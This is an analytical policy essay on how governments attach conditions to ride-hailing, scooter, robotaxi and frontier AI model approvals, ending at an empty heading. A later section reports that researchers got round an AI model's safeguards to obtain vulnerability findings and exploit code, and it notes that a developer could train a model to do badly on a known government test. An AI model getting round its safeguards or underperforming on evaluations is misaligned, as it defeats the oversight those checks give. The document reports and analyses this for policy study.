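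The early targets were very low. By August 2024 almost 20 percent of trips already qualified, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Electrification in Motion* (2024). Uber and Lyft had promised all-electric fleets by 2030 before the city acted, as the Commission (2023) noted when it adopted the rule. The city had also just offered unlimited new licences for electric cars, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2023). A drivers' union sued and the offer closed within weeks, but thousands of people had already applied.

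Growth has since slowed. *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (Hines, 2026), given to the Council, put the share at 22.7 percent in March 2026 and said the commission expected the companies to reach 25 percent. The share had risen about three points in 19 months, and the 2027 target is 17 points higher still. Uber has dropped its electric pledge, and the federal tax credit for buying an electric car ended in September 2025. The commission estimates that a Tesla Model Y costs a driver about $67,600 over five years, compared with $47,600 for a Toyota Camry Hybrid. The commission's incoming chair has said that drivers and small businesses have borne most of the cost. If the share keeps rising without the pledge and the credit, that will be much better evidence for the rule than the first two years were.

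For New York, the answer to the first two of the four questions is yes. The city turned its goals into binding numbers, and the companies have met the pay minimum and every Green Rides target that has come due. The product changed too, but partly through lockouts, which hurt the drivers the pay rule was meant to help. There is little sign that the rules changed later technology. The commission reports that no electric car that can carry a wheelchair is on sale in the United States. The Green Rides rule gives nobody a reason to build one, because a petrol van with a ramp counts in full towards the targets, as does an electric saloon that a wheelchair user cannot board.

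### London

Transport for London, which licenses taxis and private hire companies, refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017. It objected to how Uber reported serious crimes, obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks, and explained Greyball, software that could hide cars from officials. Uber kept operating while it appealed. By the time a magistrate granted a 15-month licence in June 2018, Uber had added independent directors to its British board, begun reporting crimes directly to the police, limited drivers' hours and opened a telephone line.

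In November 2019 Transport for London again refused Uber a licence. A flaw in the app had let unauthorised drivers, who carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips, add their photographs to other drivers' accounts. Uber introduced a check that compares a driver's selfie with the photograph on file, and a magistrate granted it an 18-month licence in September 2020. In 2022 Uber received a 30-month licence.

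These were safety conditions, and they worked largely because Uber could not easily give up London. In 2018 five urban areas, including London and New York, produced about a quarter of the value of its rides. But Uber had used selfie checks in the United States since 2016, so the refusal spread a technology it already had. Some Black drivers and couriers said the face-checking software did not recognise them, and in 2024 an Uber Eats courier received a settlement.

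Since January 2023, London has required every private hire vehicle licensed for the first time to be "zero emission capable", meaning it can drive at least 10 or 20 miles without exhaust emissions, depending on its overall emissions. Plug-in hybrids qualify. The rule applies to the car's owner, usually the driver, so Uber can comply without changing its app. Uber added a clean air charge to London fares in 2019 to help drivers switch to cleaner cars. It also promised an all-electric London fleet by 2025 but missed that target.

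The rule for London's black cabs had a clearer effect on design. From January 2018 every newly licensed cab had to be zero emission capable, and cabs already had to carry wheelchairs and make very tight turns. No vehicle on sale met all these conditions. The company that made the traditional cab, by then owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, built a factory near Coventry and launched a plug-in cab with a built-in ramp. More than half of London's cabs are now of the new kind, and the company has sold them abroad and made a van from the same design. Geely's money and government grants for buyers helped a lot, but probably no one would have designed such a car without the rule.

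In London, both kinds of goal became binding. After losing its licence twice, Uber changed its app and management and met the safety conditions. The private hire rule changed which cars drivers buy, but carmakers were already developing plug-in cars for the wider market. There is a strong case that the black cab rule changed later technology, but not that the other two measures did. The black cab rule applied to the vehicle, required electric power and wheelchair access in the same car, and covered a market that one manufacturer depended on.

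### Austin

In December 2015 Austin's city council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks. The requirement was to cover nearly all driving hours by early 2017. Uber and Lyft preferred checks by private firms that search records by name, which let them recruit drivers faster. They gathered signatures to force a vote on replacing the ordinance and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. In May 2016 about 56 percent of voters chose to keep the ordinance, and both companies left Austin within two days.

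Uber and Lyft could have accepted the condition. Uber's drivers in New York already gave fingerprints, and Uber had stayed in Houston under a similar rule, though Lyft had left. Austin was smaller than either city, and its market share was far below the level at which a company would redesign its product rather than leave, as in the example of the two car designs. Uber and Lyft probably also wanted to discourage other cities from copying the rule.

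Ride-hailing continued in Austin after Uber and Lyft left. Several smaller companies moved in, and local technology entrepreneurs founded a non-profit, RideAustin. All of them accepted fingerprinting. A team led by Robert Hampshire of the University of Michigan surveyed former Uber and Lyft users and found that about two in five had switched to another app for the kind of trip they used to take. About as many now drove themselves, and roughly one in eleven had bought a car. Some of the new apps failed under heavy demand during the city's South by Southwest festival in March 2017.

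Nobody knows whether the replacements would eventually have matched Uber, because in May 2017 Texas passed a law that gave the state sole power to regulate ride-hailing. The law did not require fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft returned the day the governor signed it. Most of the replacements soon left, and RideAustin closed in 2020.

Texas was following a pattern that the companies had promoted in state capitals for years. By 2018, 41 states had limited their cities' power to regulate ride-hailing, according to the National League of Cities, which represents city governments and opposes such laws. This kind of preemption lets a company overturn a city's condition by winning majority support in the state legislature.

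Austin set a binding safety condition, but the companies with most of the market did not meet it or change their product. For a year, other companies with different driver checks served the city. A Texas law then removed the protection those companies depended on, and the market later developed as if there had been no vote. New York City avoided this because the state's 2017 ride-hailing law left the city's own rules in place.

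### California

California has regulated ride-hailing at state level since 2013. Its cities therefore have little say, but the state can set conditions for a very large market. Two of these are steering conditions.

The Clean Miles Standard, which the state's air regulator adopted in 2021 under a 2018 law, sets two yearly targets for Uber and Lyft. Electric miles must rise from 2 percent of the total in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2030. Carbon dioxide per passenger-mile must fall from 252 grams in 2023 to zero in 2030. The second target counts miles driven without a passenger, so a company can make progress by shortening the drive to each pickup, filling more seats or recruiting drivers with electric cars.

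As in New York, the first targets were easy. More than a tenth of Uber's California miles were already electric when the state required 4 percent. About a quarter of new cars sold in California in 2023 were electric, so ride-hailing would have moved toward electric cars anyway. Uber paid drivers extra for electric trips and let passengers book electric cars, but it did the same in places without a mandate. The 30 percent target for 2026 is the first that requires much more than the general trend would produce, and companies report on each year only after it ends.

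The wheelchair-access programme, Access for All, began charging companies in July 2019. The state utilities commission set the fee at ten cents a trip, twice the legal minimum. A company can deduct what it spends on accessible service in a county if it shows that vehicles are available and arrive quickly enough. The remaining fees go to local bodies, which pay other providers to run accessible rides.

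The money has bought some service, but slowly and unevenly. Local bodies took about three years to start funding rides, and the companies' own accessible service is concentrated in large urban counties. Uber obtained many of its accessible rides by contracting with MV Transportation, which already ran vans for disabled passengers, so wheelchair users got more rides while ordinary Uber cars stayed the same. This is similar to the imaginary city in which a robotaxi company hires ordinary vans with ramps.

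Both of California's goals became binding. The companies met the early emission targets and paid the access fee, but neither programme clearly changed the product. The access fee was never likely to affect later technology, because a company can simply pay it. The emission standard still could, if California keeps the targets for the next four years.

### Shared bicycles and scooters

Cities have more bargaining power over shared bicycle and scooter companies than over ride-hailing companies, because bicycle and scooter companies leave their vehicles on public streets and pavements. Several companies often compete for a limited number of permits, so a city can choose the bidder that offers the most.

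Brown, Howell and Creger collected the rules of 239 American programmes for *Mobility for the People* (2022) and found that 62 percent had at least one requirement meant to widen access. The most common were a way to rent without a smartphone (36 percent), a cash payment option (33 percent) and reduced fares (32 percent). Only 5 percent required vehicles adapted for disabled riders.

Two case studies show how competition helps. Baltimore's staff were unsure whether companies could provide adapted vehicles yet, so the city gave bidders that had them a higher score instead of requiring them. This warned the industry that the city might require them later, without leaving it short of operators. Washington expected companies to object when it required free half-hour rides for people on low incomes, but none did. It later let companies that signed up more low-income riders put more scooters on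 the street, which gave them a commercial reason to pursue the city's goal.

Short permits also let cities correct their mistakes. During Baltimore's trial, companies left scooters at the edges of the poorer districts they had to serve, so the city tightened the rule and began checking twice a day. Chicago raised the share of scooters that companies had to place in priority areas from 25 percent in its first trial to 50 percent in its second. Staged permits like these would fit constructive technology assessment, but Brown and colleagues found that few cities had asked residents beforehand whether they wanted scooters.

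A company can still meet a requirement while doing little for the people it is meant to help. In Portland, Oregon, people could sign up in person for Spin's reduced fare only on Mondays between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m. Just 15 percent of programmes rewarded companies for meeting the requirements or penalised them for failing to. Most programmes collected data from the companies, but little of it showed who was riding, so the study could not determine which requirements worked.

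Equity requirements have since become more common. Brown, DeBruine and colleagues (2024), in *Equity Requirements in US Micromobility Programs Are on the Rise*, found at least one such requirement in 70 percent of 243 programmes. Among programmes launched or updated in 2023 and 2024, 17 percent required adapted vehicles, compared with 6 percent of earlier ones. The rate of enforcement barely changed, at 16 percent.

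Cities also cannot count on competition among operators. Charleston's staff feared that strict terms would leave them with no bidders, and the number of large operators has shrunk. Once a city has chosen a company, that company can gain the stronger bargaining position. Lyft runs Citi Bike, New York's main bike-share system, and *The Big Lyft* (Duggan, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the company had gained considerable leverage over the city as Mayor Zohran Mamdani sought cheaper rides. Lyft agreed to a fare cap in November. But the mayor would not promise more service to meet the extra demand that lower fares would bring, according to *Mamdani Won't Guarantee More Citi Bike Service* (Duggan, 2026).

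### How far to trust the cases

These cases are biased in two ways, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Cities chose rules that suited their own circumstances, which makes conditions look more effective than they would be in an ordinary city. New York wrote a detailed pay formula because it already collected data on every trip and knew that Uber would not leave. If a smaller city copied the formula, Uber might leave, as it did in Austin. Companies also look more defiant than they usually are, because newspapers rarely report that a company quietly accepted a condition.

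Other things changed at the same time. Electric cars became cheaper and then lost their American subsidy. The pandemic cut New York's app trips to about a fifth of their usual number in April 2020, which makes it nearly impossible to follow the pay rule's effects past its first year. By the commission's figures, full-time drivers there earned about $61 an hour before expenses in 2025, up from $46 in 2019, but inflation accounts for much of the increase. The commission also counts hours differently from the study by Koustas and colleagues, which put hourly pay in 2019 at about $31.

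The timing of some changes makes explanations other than the rules unlikely. Lockouts appeared where the formula rewarded them, and Uber and Lyft left Austin within days of the vote and returned on the day the law changed. Claims about slower changes, such as the spread of electric cars, need a comparison with places that had no rule, and only the pay study made one.

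## Case records: permits for robotaxis

Uber and Lyft negotiated with many cities one at a time, but robotaxi companies in California negotiate with the state. A company needs two state permits before it can sell driverless rides.

### California's two permits

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. It issues permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing without one, and deployment (commercial use). The driverless permits specify where, how fast and in what weather the cars may drive.

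The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a robotaxi company may carry passengers. It licenses these companies as charter carriers, the category that covers limousines. Companies in its pilot programme must give free rides, while those in its deployment programme can charge. The Department of Motor Vehicles judges the driving, so it mainly handles incidents such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

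San Francisco's transport agencies wanted a "sandbox" in which local governments could try out their own terms. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) rejected the idea in its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020). It feared conflicting local rules and thought the plan would give cities a "veto power". It encouraged companies to work with cities but did not require them to.

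### Four goals, one of them binding

The same decision set four goals for the industry and allowed companies to charge fares. Only the passenger safety goal came with substantial conditions.

| Goal | Binding conditions | Reporting duties |
|---|---|---|
| Protect passenger safety | A DMV permit, a Passenger Safety Plan for driverless service, adult riders only | Incidents, complaints, payouts |
| Extend the benefits to all, including disabled people | No minimum service, but the safety plan must cover disabled passengers | Accessible vehicles in service; accessible rides requested, provided and missed |
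| Improve options for disadvantaged and low-income communities | None | Where trips begin and end, contact with community advocates |
| Reduce emissions | None | Electric miles, miles without passengers, charging |

The companies argued that targets were premature because nobody had run a robotaxi service at scale, and that some targets might require technology that did not exist. Waymo said the effects could be "minimal, or they could be extremely detrimental". San Francisco, Los Angeles and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, agreed that it was too early for uniform performance standards, but they wanted the commission to set more detailed goals and let companies sell rides only after meeting them. The Sierra Club predicted that companies would later fight to keep whatever rules they started with, and the California Council for the Blind warned that early technical decisions become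 de facto standards. Together, the two sides' arguments describe Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and the technology is hard to change later.

The commission mostly sided with the companies. It promised to hold workshops and to reconsider targets once the industry was more mature, but set no date or fleet size for doing so. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF) and Disability Rights California had objected that the draft deliberately left out access requirements, in DREDF's *Comments on Proposed Decision of California PUC Commissioner Shiroma*. San Francisco's agencies asked for a rehearing, which the commission denied in its *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing*.

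### What happened on each goal

The companies' quarterly reports show that driverless passenger service grew quickly. It averaged less than 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022, according to the CPUC. It exceeded 138,000 miles in the next quarter and had passed two million by the quarter ending in May 2024. Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024* (2026) reports that Waymo's ridership rose nearly 500 percent in 19 months.

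The emissions goal was the easiest to meet. Cruise and Waymo used battery cars for their paid driverless services in California, so those passenger miles were electric. The permit did not cause the companies to choose electric cars. In 2018 Waymo had announced a plan to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, and Cruise told the CPUC before the 2020 decision that its fleet was entirely electric. The Clean Miles Standard, the state's emission rule for ride-hailing, also covers robotaxi companies, as the CPUC confirmed when it set up that programme. An all-electric fleet meets the standard's targets without further effort, however many miles the cars drive empty.

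A Waymo Jaguar can carry a folded wheelchair in the boot, but not a passenger who has to stay seated in one. Waymo has offered those passengers vans with human drivers, much as Uber did under the state's ride-hailing programme. The commission receives quarterly reports on how many requests for accessible rides went unmet, but there is no minimum level of service that companies must provide.

In 2020 the commission declined to require electric cars because it saw the same difficulties as in requiring wheelchair-accessible cars. The companies then chose electric cars without being required to, but did not build cars with ramps. Electric cars are cheap to run and suit a fleet that returns to a depot, so the companies had their own reasons to choose them.

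The evidence on disadvantaged communities is weaker. Service has spread well beyond its first San Francisco neighbourhoods. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that Waymo won approval in August 2026 to cover the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The larger area probably includes more poor districts, but the approval does not require Waymo to serve them, and Waymo said it would not start everywhere at once.

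Arizona provides a rough comparison. It set no equivalent of California's four goals, yet Waymo ran the same electric Jaguars in Phoenix, also without ramps, which suggests that the goals did not change the cars. The permits did lead to public trip data, written safety plans and slower expansion, which a company would not have volunteered. Commission staff approved the 2026 expansion more than six months after Waymo applied (CPUC 2026), although the DMV had cleared the same areas the year before.

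### San Francisco and Cruise

Cruise, controlled by General Motors, was the first company to get the commission's permit to charge for driverless rides. Cruise (2021) argued in its application that its service advanced all four goals. The commission approved the permit in June 2022 for up to 30 cars, late at night, in part of San Francisco.

By the summer of 2023, both Cruise and Waymo wanted to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city objected that the cars stopped in traffic and got in the way of buses and emergency crews. The fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year. On August 10, the commission approved both companies' requests by three votes to one.

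The city's objections carried little weight partly because the commission had limited what it would examine. In 2020 it had rejected San Francisco's proposed goal of improving safety for all road users, reasoning that the DMV already assessed the driving. In 2023 it therefore mainly considered whether each company had a satisfactory plan to protect its passengers. The draft of CPUC's *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC’s Application* (2023) found that Waymo's plan reasonably addressed its proposed service. Waymo's approval later survived a legal challenge.

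A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Then, on October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise had not told it about the dragging, which it learned of from another government agency. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Under the 2020 decision, this automatically suspended the commission's permit too.

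Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days and later paid the commission a penalty of $112,500. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, ended its robotaxi work in December 2024.

Weeks before the crash, Cruise had shown a prototype robotaxi with a ramp and a way to secure a wheelchair. In 2024, General Motors shelved the vehicle it was based on. No rule had required the prototype, so no other company had to take up the work when Cruise stopped. The suspension was a justified response to a serious failure, but the case shows that a public goal is fragile when it depends on one company's plans.

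### The freeway bar

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV found that earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not stopped the cars from entering work zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything at the Highway 101 site.

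The DMV had suspended Cruise's whole permit, but it only restricted Waymo's, so Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the restriction would last until Waymo corrected the problems. A narrow penalty like this is easier to use against a service many people depend on, because most riders can keep using it.

Waymo also paused freeway trips in every other market, although the order applied only to California. The California halt was Waymo's second on the state's freeways in 2026, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The wider pause makes sense because the same driving system runs in Los Angeles and Phoenix, so a fault found in California is probably present in Phoenix too, and the repair will be useful in both cities. A ramp fitted to meet one state's access condition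 is easier to leave out elsewhere. Safety conditions may therefore spread beyond the place that imposes them more readily than access conditions do.

### The rulemaking in late 2026

The California Public Utilities Commission opened a new proceeding on robotaxis in August 2025. Its announcement listed unresolved subjects such as partnerships with other carriers and privately owned autonomous vehicles (CPUC, 2025). In September 2026, the commission proposed the first large batch of rules, which dealt with exemptions, public maps of operating areas, airports, reinstatement after a suspension and new types of vehicle. None sets a target for wheelchair access, disadvantaged communities or emissions. The proceeding remains open, so the commission could still add targets.

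The part on new vehicles is a missed opportunity. A company that adds a new model to its driverless deployment service would have to show the DMV's authorisation and update its safety plan and passenger notice, but would not have to say whether a wheelchair user can board. Yet a ramp is cheapest to include at that stage, especially in purpose-built robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, such as those of Amazon's Zoox. The commission put off larger policy changes for these vehicles because they are at an early stage and there is little data about them. It gave a similar reason in 2020.

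On December 3 the commissioners voted 5–0 to drop the commission's own approval step for airport service, although each airport must still agree (Hale 2026, *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*). Local officials and ride-hailing drivers had instead urged the commission to hand regulation to local leaders, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

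At a 2026 symposium, State Senator Scott Wiener called for good regulation "without putting requirements on AVs that are not possible to meet". This standard would rule out technology forcing but not a requirement for wheelchair ramps, which are an old technology. Securing a wheelchair without a driver's help is still hard, however.

### Why safety rules moved faster

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the pedestrian was hurt, while the commission has gone six years without turning its access goal into a service target. The two are not fully comparable, because the DMV had a rule to enforce and the commission has not set one for access.

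Safety improvements can also be slow when they need a new rule. By 2023, San Francisco was complaining that robotaxis blocked emergency crews. The California Legislature acted in 2024, but the requirements to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and fit cars with two-way voice equipment began only in July 2026, according to a legislative bill analysis. In December 2025, before those requirements began, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stuck in traffic.

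The DMV can act within days because it has a general power to stop a dangerous service, even when no rule covers the particular fault, as when a car dragged someone while pulling over. The commission has no comparable power for its steering goals, though it could create one with data it already collects. If a company failed to provide 300 of the 1,000 accessible rides requested in a quarter, for example, its permit could freeze its fleet at its current size until the share of unmet requests fell below a set level, such as 10 percent. This would give the company a commercial reason to meet more requests, without the commission having to shut down a service that other people use. The commission would also need to audit the requests, because a company can lower the number of unmet ones by making accessible rides hard to find in its app.

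The companies' own interest in avoiding crashes probably helped too. Cruise stopped operating in other states, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways, without waiting for regulators to act. Even a well-written access rule would not have the help of that self-interest.

### Boston, New York and Wuhan

Some governments have tried to protect jobs or keep a person in the car. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. It would also require a study of the effects, with a role for labour representatives, before any commercial service. New York State requires a person behind the wheel. New York City let Waymo begin testing up to eight cars in August 2025, with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. Early in 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial service outside the city, but withdrew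 the plan within weeks for lack of support in the legislature.

These measures are stricter than anything California did for its three steering goals. But a company cannot comply with them and still sell a driverless ride, so companies will probably stay away. That protects existing drivers for as long as the measures last, but it gives Waymo no reason to develop a different kind of robotaxi, because the measures forbid the product's main feature.

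A safety rule can require a person in the car until the company meets set conditions. Boston used a version of this in 2017, when it let the start-up nuTonomy test in one industrial district with a driver aboard and allowed testing in harder conditions as the company completed set numbers of miles. Neither the 2025 ordinance nor New York's law specified a safety record that would release a company from the requirement, so both look at least partly like employment measures.

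Wuhan, in central China, set out to build a robotaxi industry. In 2022 the city allowed the technology company Baidu to charge for rides with no staff in the car, and by 2024 Baidu had about 400 robotaxis there. Their discounted fares were far lower than ordinary taxi fares, and a local taxi company complained to the authorities that the robotaxis were taking its drivers' livelihoods. The city kept expanding the service, and new local rules to promote the industry took effect in 2025.

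China's national guidelines from late 2023 let fully driverless taxis use remote safety operators but require at least one for every three vehicles. A fleet of 400 cars on the road would need 134 operators on duty. Unlike a rule requiring an operator in every car, this leaves room for a driverless business. The rule is meant for safety but also creates some jobs, though far fewer than 400 taxis would, and they may not go to the drivers who lost theirs.

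In August 2026 Nevada authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 driverless cars in the Las Vegas area during its first 12 months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). A first-year cap could become a staged permit, under which a company could expand its fleet only if it provided accessible cars. In a letter to Congress, CCD (2025), a coalition of disability organisations, asked that any federal law on autonomous vehicles leave states and cities free to require more accessible vehicles and services.

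### Public learning and public benefit

Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, argued in a 2018 article on self-driving cars that society learns about the technology while the technology learns about society, and that regulators should ask who is learning, what and how. The article examined a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry. A company can use such a crash as data to improve its software, but the public needs to learn other things from it, such as what the system cannot do and whether people understand that. Stilgoe wanted governments to organise this wider learning, which is close to the idea of social learning in constructive technology assessment.

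California did part of this. Its quarterly reports cover where people travel and which ride requests companies fail to meet, and the 2020 decision made companies justify any secrecy in detail. But Waymo sued the DMV in 2022 to keep parts of its permit application confidential, and a judge sided with Waymo. Cruise's conduct after the 2023 crash was worse because it left the regulator without the most important fact. The DMV has since changed what it collects. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* described draft rules that would replace annual counts of human takeovers from the software with more frequent reports of system failures. The draft would also require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026) reported that the DMV adopted its new rules in April 2026.

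Officials learn about driving from these quarterly reports. The public would also have to discuss what the service is for, and the reports alone are no substitute for that discussion. The commission asked companies to describe how they had used advocates' feedback but did not give the advocates a say over the next vehicle.

The companies respond that the service itself is the public benefit, so rules that delay it also delay the benefit. Waymo argued in 2020 that charging fares would encourage companies to serve more places, including low-income areas. The argument has some merit, since a blind passenger can use an ordinary robotaxi without a ramp, and there is no driver to refuse a guide dog. But adding more ordinary robotaxis does not help someone who cannot leave their wheelchair.

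The evidence for robotaxis is strongest on safety. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had compared more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with the record of comparable human drivers and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo ran the comparison and chose the human benchmark itself, but an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, based on liability claims, also found large reductions, so the direction of the result is convincing. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be involved in only about three over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

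An average can also fail to show a particular fault. A car that avoids most ordinary collisions may still misread traffic cones, and a freeway work crew has little protection from a car that does. The DMV could accept Waymo's whole comparison and still have good reason to keep the company's cars off freeways until they stop driving into work zones.

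## Documents and cases: government approval of AI models and products

California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Waymo off the freeways under a permit that sets out where the company's cars may drive. Governments are less consistent in how they review AI models and software. The United States uses a secret test, China publishes the scores needed to pass, and Utah negotiates with one company at a time.

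Besides safety and steering conditions, these reviews include security and political conditions. Security conditions guard against hostile users, such as hackers or foreign armies. Political conditions control which opinions a product may express, or favour some people because of their politics.

### The June order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, told security officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The officials also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

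Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another three weeks would therefore wait 51 days before selling to everyone else. News reports, such as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

The order does not authorise mandatory licences, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials held a model for 60 days, its developer could not rely on the 30-day limit to sue them.

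Analysts disagree about whether developers can stay out of the voluntary scheme in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if large developers decline to join or officials define covered models too narrowly. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, expected most large developers to join. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer can find out only by asking. Events in the following weeks supported Reddy's prediction.

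### Who lost access to Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* also distinguishes the order from the wider shutdown. Many accounts simplify these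 events. The Center for American Progress, for example, wrote that the controls removed the public's access to both models, although the public had never had access to Mythos and the order on Fable applied only to foreign nationals.

The condition covered only some users, but it cut off everyone because Anthropic could not tell which users those were. A few weeks' notice might have let the company build a nationality check and keep serving Americans.

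On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was back on sale around the world the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what alarmed the government. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic answered that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the report down, but the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have only the company's account of the evidence.

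The terms for lifting the controls also cover models that Anthropic has yet to build. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep these promises, so they are hard to call voluntary.

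Anthropic also changed the product. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which now blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model. The fix made Fable less helpful, because the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. All this took 18 days, far less time than any of the steering conditions on ride-hailing or robotaxis took to change a product.

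The dispute may also lead to a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) is. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. If governments accepted the scale, they would have a published threshold for acting, which they did not have in June.

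### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of launching them openly as planned. OpenAI wrote that it did this at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That was formally correct, but the same government had imposed export controls on a rival's models two weeks earlier, which makes a request hard to refuse. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, and the models went on general sale on July 9.

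Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*) that officials had to approve each one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about "the government picking the customers", which fits Gao's account better.

Choosing the partners also decides who benefits first. A bank on the list can use the model to search its own software for flaws before criminals get a similar tool. A software company on the list can start building products that competitors cannot yet match. A 13-day wait does limited damage, but new models now arrive every few months, and a company that is always on the list would always have a head start. Reddy points out that this makes taking part in the scheme a competitive asset.

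The June order has a passage on cybersecurity tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but it reserves no places for them among the trusted partners. The stated purpose of choosing partners is security, so an official could fill the list with large banks and cloud companies and still follow the order. Reserving places for these hospitals, banks and utilities would have made the passage a public-goal condition.

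### A framework that the public cannot read

The officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of August 1. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On August 4, the White House showed the framework to more than ten companies at a closed meeting, Gao reported. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September. A month later, Conner listed basic questions that were still open, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

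Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review exempts open models, which anyone can download. This is a strange gap for security, since open models are the hardest to withdraw. The exemption could also give companies a slight, unintended incentive to publish their models, because a closed model faces a review of up to 30 days and an open one faces none. The effect is likely to be small for the largest developers, whose income from selling access is probably worth far more than avoiding a month's delay.

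In September, 28 organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework. In a letter that ARI (2026) organised with the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and invites regulatory capture. Stan (2026) made a similar point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The exemption for open models weakens the argument for now, because a laboratory that publishes its models faces no review, but the argument still applies to a small company that sells a closed model.

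The government has good reason to keep the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. The letter accepts that the government may withhold some parts. But publishing the time limits, the appeal route and the rules for choosing partners would not help a hacker.

### Were the approvals political?

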